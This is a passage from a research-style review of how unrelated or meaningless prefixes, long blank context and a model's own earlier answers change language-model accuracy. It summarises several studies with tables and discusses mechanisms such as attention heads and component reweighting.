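| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by 4.3 points on average. Most questions changed very little, and the 10% that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88% of the total change.

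If the pseudo-words are neutral, these changes are failures of context-robustness, and we can judge their size with the tolerant version of the theorem. An average drop of 10 points in GPT-5.5's worst-hit tenth requires η, the limit on how far a prefix can move an answer's log probability within a component, to be at least 0.20. The minimum is 0.54 for GPT-5.4 and 1.03 for Mistral Large 3. In the earlier example with Δ = 2, an η of 1 was already too large for any guarantee.

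The changes might still be reweighting. If only two components were involved, short and long prefixes should affect the same questions in the same proportions. For GPT-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens of pseudo-words had a correlation of 0.59 with those after 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those after 10,000. For GPT-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. Noise lowers any correlation, but the higher figures suggest that the measurements can detect a shared pattern. They may be somewhat inflated, because both comparisons probably used the same answers without a prefix. Two fixed components therefore seem to describe the changes poorly. A larger family could still fit, since long and short prefixes might shift weight between different members.

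The questions whose answers changed also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so one can't predict from reading a question whether it will be sensitive.

In GPT-5.4, 62% of the errors that the prefix introduced on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes. Working through a problem in writing gives a model a chance to avoid these. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in its worst-hit tenth of questions shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Training after the base stage often made models less stable. On an older exam, the worst-hit tenth of questions dropped by 24.5 points in the base version of Gemma 4 12B and by 40.7 in the instruction-trained version. Instruction-trained models had also generally done worst in Falck and colleagues' tests.

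### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five small base models released between 2019 and 2024. They measured logits, the raw scores a network converts into token probabilities. In their running example, the query is "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Germany's capital city is Berlin" before it raised the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8. "The capital of France is Paris", which acts as a demonstration, raised it by 1.8. "Computers are useful" carries no obvious evidence about the answer but lowered the logit by 1.1.

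A lower logit doesn't always mean a lower probability, because subtracting 1 from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The logit margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is more informative, since it equals the log odds between the two. The table gives average changes on factual queries. The short prefix was an unrelated fact, and the long one was a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens, filtered to exclude the answer and words close to it in meaning.

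| Model | Logit, short prefix | Margin, short prefix | Logit, long prefix | Margin, long prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

After the short prefix, most of the fall in Llama's logit was shared with the strongest rival, and the odds between the two fell by only about a quarter. The long prefix cut those odds by 70%. In Qwen, the short prefix helped. In a separate test of length, the shift in the logit stopped growing at about 50 tokens. (The study's default was to choose whichever unrelated sentence did most damage to each query, so some of its short-prefix effects may be larger than usual.)

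By Kukreja and colleagues' measure, what the models had retrieved about Germany stayed effectively unchanged when the prefix was added. To test whether words copied from the prefix directly reduced support for "Berlin", they selected twenty attention heads per model that attended to the prefix and gave less support to the right answer. They split each head's output into the part from the prefix and the part from everything else. The part from the prefix promoted words such as "computers" but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The loss came from the other part, which had become weaker. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' combined support for the right answer fell by 2.95, and the part from the prefix accounted for only 0.04 of that. A head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so a prefix on any topic can take some of it.

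The researchers then tried to undo the damage on four tasks that mix irrelevant material with a problem or its supporting text. Eight irrelevant paragraphs cut Llama's accuracy on one of these, HotpotQA, from 68% to 18%. Blocking about ten heads from reading the context at the final token brought it back to 47%. Across all tasks and models, this mask recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. (For one task the main text gives a recovery of 63% and an appendix 45%. The lower figure would bring the average down to about 52%.)

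Replacing the final token's whole activation with the one from a run without the irrelevant material recovered 98%, but only two layers remained after the replacement. By that point the activation largely determines the next token, so the replacement nearly copies in the answer from that run, and a high recovery is expected.

The mask is better evidence about the mechanism, but on the simple factual queries it raised Llama's logit for the right answer by only 0.009 after a short prefix and 0.015 after a long one, far less than the losses in the table. The selected heads may matter mainly when a model has to search long passages.

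When the prefix stated the answer, masking twenty such heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by at most 0.024, compared with 0.075 to 0.189 when the researchers masked heads that specialise in retrieving answers. Useful evidence and interference therefore seem to act through largely different heads. The mixture represents only the evidence, but reweighting could account for some of the interference, because an unrelated sentence may be evidence that the text jumps between topics, and a base model has to predict such text too.

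### Confident and uncertain answers

A prefix that adds 0.5 to the log odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 62%, but an answer that starts at 99% only rises to 99.4%. Uncertain answers should therefore flip more easily, even if a prefix shifts the log odds of every answer by the same amount.

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, suggest that most of the loss in accuracy comes early because a short conversation is enough to flip uncertain answers, while even a long one leaves confident answers unchanged. They put up to 64,000 tokens of other people's chatbot conversations before 198 graduate-level science questions and tested six models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.3% after 4,000 tokens and was still 45.8% after 64,000. At the two longest lengths, the models lost between 3.5% and 13% of their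 original accuracy.

The pseudo-word experiment gives some support to the idea, which Hankache and colleagues did not test. A model's uncertainty about a question without a prefix correlated at 0.21 with how much the prefix changed its success rate, with the two measured on separate samples. The link also held on the log-odds scale, so it isn't only because success rates can shift further when the model is uncertain. Uncertainty barely predicted whether the change would help or hurt.

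Length alone can't explain the drop in accuracy after conversations. Shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein* barely changed most models' accuracy, and GPT-4o scored 52.0% after 64,000 tokens of them. Unlike these passages, the conversations contained answers from weaker chatbots such as Vicuna 33B. In the mixture model, those answers would be evidence for a component that answers less well, so ordinary reweighting would explain the drop. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one could replace the chatbots' answers with better ones and measure accuracy again.

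The largest drop in the study occurred mostly because Gemini 1.5 Flash often gave its answer in a form that the scoring program could not read. The model scored 47.6% with the query alone, but 12.8% when the instructions appeared only at the start, followed by 64,000 tokens of questions and answers from other subjects. Repeating the instructions just before the query raised the score to 43.8%.

### Longer queries depend less on the prefix

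Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured probabilities instead of counting answers. As the query, they gave three open models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of 50,000 web passages, and they computed the probability of the exact 32 tokens that followed in the original. They then repeated the measurement with either the most or the least related document from a separate collection as the prefix. They counted a continuation as recalled if its log probability was above −16, which is a probability of about one in nine million.

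The table compares the passages that each model recalled with no prefix and with the least related document as the prefix. Each figure is the number of passages recalled in both conditions as a share of the number recalled in at least one.

| Length of query | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 72% | 64% | 73% |
| 64 tokens | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| 128 tokens | 93% | 91% | 95% |

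With 64-token queries, Llama recalled 384 passages without a prefix and 384 with the unrelated document. The overlap implies that it recalled 20 passages only without the document and 20 others only with it.

The flips were concentrated near the threshold, partly because a passage there needs only a small change to cross it. The changes also became smaller as queries got longer, which is more informative. Among passages that Llama recalled in at least one condition, the unrelated document changed the log probability by a median of −0.34 for 32-token queries, −0.06 for 64 and −0.03 for 128. Even some confident predictions changed substantially. After a retrieved question about statistical plots, the probability of one continuation fell from about 6% to almost zero.

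The mixture can explain the effect of query length if queries carry evidence about which component applies. Suppose a prefix adds 2 to the log odds of A. If the query leaves the components equally likely, the prefix raises A's weight from 50% to 88%. If a longer query has already raised the log odds to 6, the prefix raises A's weight only from 99.8% to 99.97%. Request-independence rules this explanation out. The other possible explanation is that a long enough extract leaves little doubt about the next words under any component, so it hardly matters which component has the weight, or whether the prefix has slightly disturbed it.

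### Length without content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 spaces before problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 17 for Mistral 7B. A prefix can hardly be less distracting than blank text, but a long run of spaces is so unusual that it might still favour some component.

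In another experiment, Du and colleagues inserted filler between the facts of a problem and its question, then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. This changed only the distance between the two parts of the problem, yet with 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, the older exam, fell from 62.8% to 41.7%. Masked filler can't give the model evidence about components, so reweighting by the filler doesn't explain this drop. The filler split the query, so this was not strictly a test of a prefix, but the result fits Chlon and colleagues' finding that much of the effect of demonstration order came from position numbers.

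The larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 visible spaces inside the problem, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on the mathematics set GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on GSM8K. In the 2026 experiment with pseudo-words, GPT-5.5's results on its worst-hit tenth of questions stopped declining after about 100 tokens, but GPT-5.4's continued to decline up to 10,000.

### The model's own earlier answers

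Scores often fall during a conversation, but a conversation changes several things at once. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second, which may have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) avoids this problem by revealing a single question piece by piece over several turns. Answers were still worse than when the model received the whole question at once, whether or not a search system supplied documents.

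*FronTalk* (2026) gives some idea of how much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores comes from length. On its web-design tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.1 in a single turn and 42.0 over several turns with up to 30,000 tokens of history. Limiting the history to 10,000 tokens raised the multi-turn score to 47.8, closing about a sixth of the gap.

Much of the rest may come from what the model itself wrote earlier. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2, varying amounts of the history from real conversations. They estimate that 36.4% of users' later messages could be answered without any history. For those messages, the history is an unrelated or loosely related prefix. Removing the whole history made responses worse overall, as expected, since the other messages depend on it. But replacing each earlier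 answer with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text.

Keeping full answers in context also lets mistakes spread to later answers. In one conversation, a user received code for plotting data with one method, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method when it could see its earlier answer, but wrote correct code when it couldn't. On mathematics problems revealed in stages, Huang and colleagues found that keeping the model's past responses lowered accuracy and removing them recovered part of the loss.

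An earlier question and answer has the same form as a demonstration, so some of this could be reweighting towards a component that makes mistakes. The copied setting is harder to explain that way because, like the locker code in the previous section, it came from the text of the earlier answer itself.

The table sets out when behaviour after a prefix agrees with behaviour on the query alone.

| Condition | Agreement with the query alone | Basis |
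|---|---|---|
| Neutral prefix and context-robust components | Exact | Derivation above |
| Meaningless text, average accuracy | Close in most of the models tested | Zhang and colleagues |
| Meaningless text, individual questions | Close for most, with large changes in a minority | Zhang and colleagues |
| Passages from novels, average accuracy | Close in most models from 2024 | Hankache and colleagues |
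| Unrelated chatbot conversations | Accuracy lower by 3.5% to 13% of its original value | Hankache and colleagues |
| Instructions far from the query | Poor in several models, mainly because of format | Hankache and colleagues |
| Short extract to continue | Moderate, with many changes near the threshold | Satvaty and colleagues |
| Long extract to continue | Over 90% overlap in what the model recalls | Satvaty and colleagues |
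| Thousands of blank tokens, small models | Accuracy lower by up to 20 points | Du and colleagues |
| The model's own earlier answers | Often poor, since errors can carry over | Huang and colleagues |
| Demonstrations that favour one component | Should differ, by an amount that Bayes' rule gives | Earlier sections |
| Facts or rules that the query depends on | Should differ, and a few fixed components cannot predict how | Previous section |
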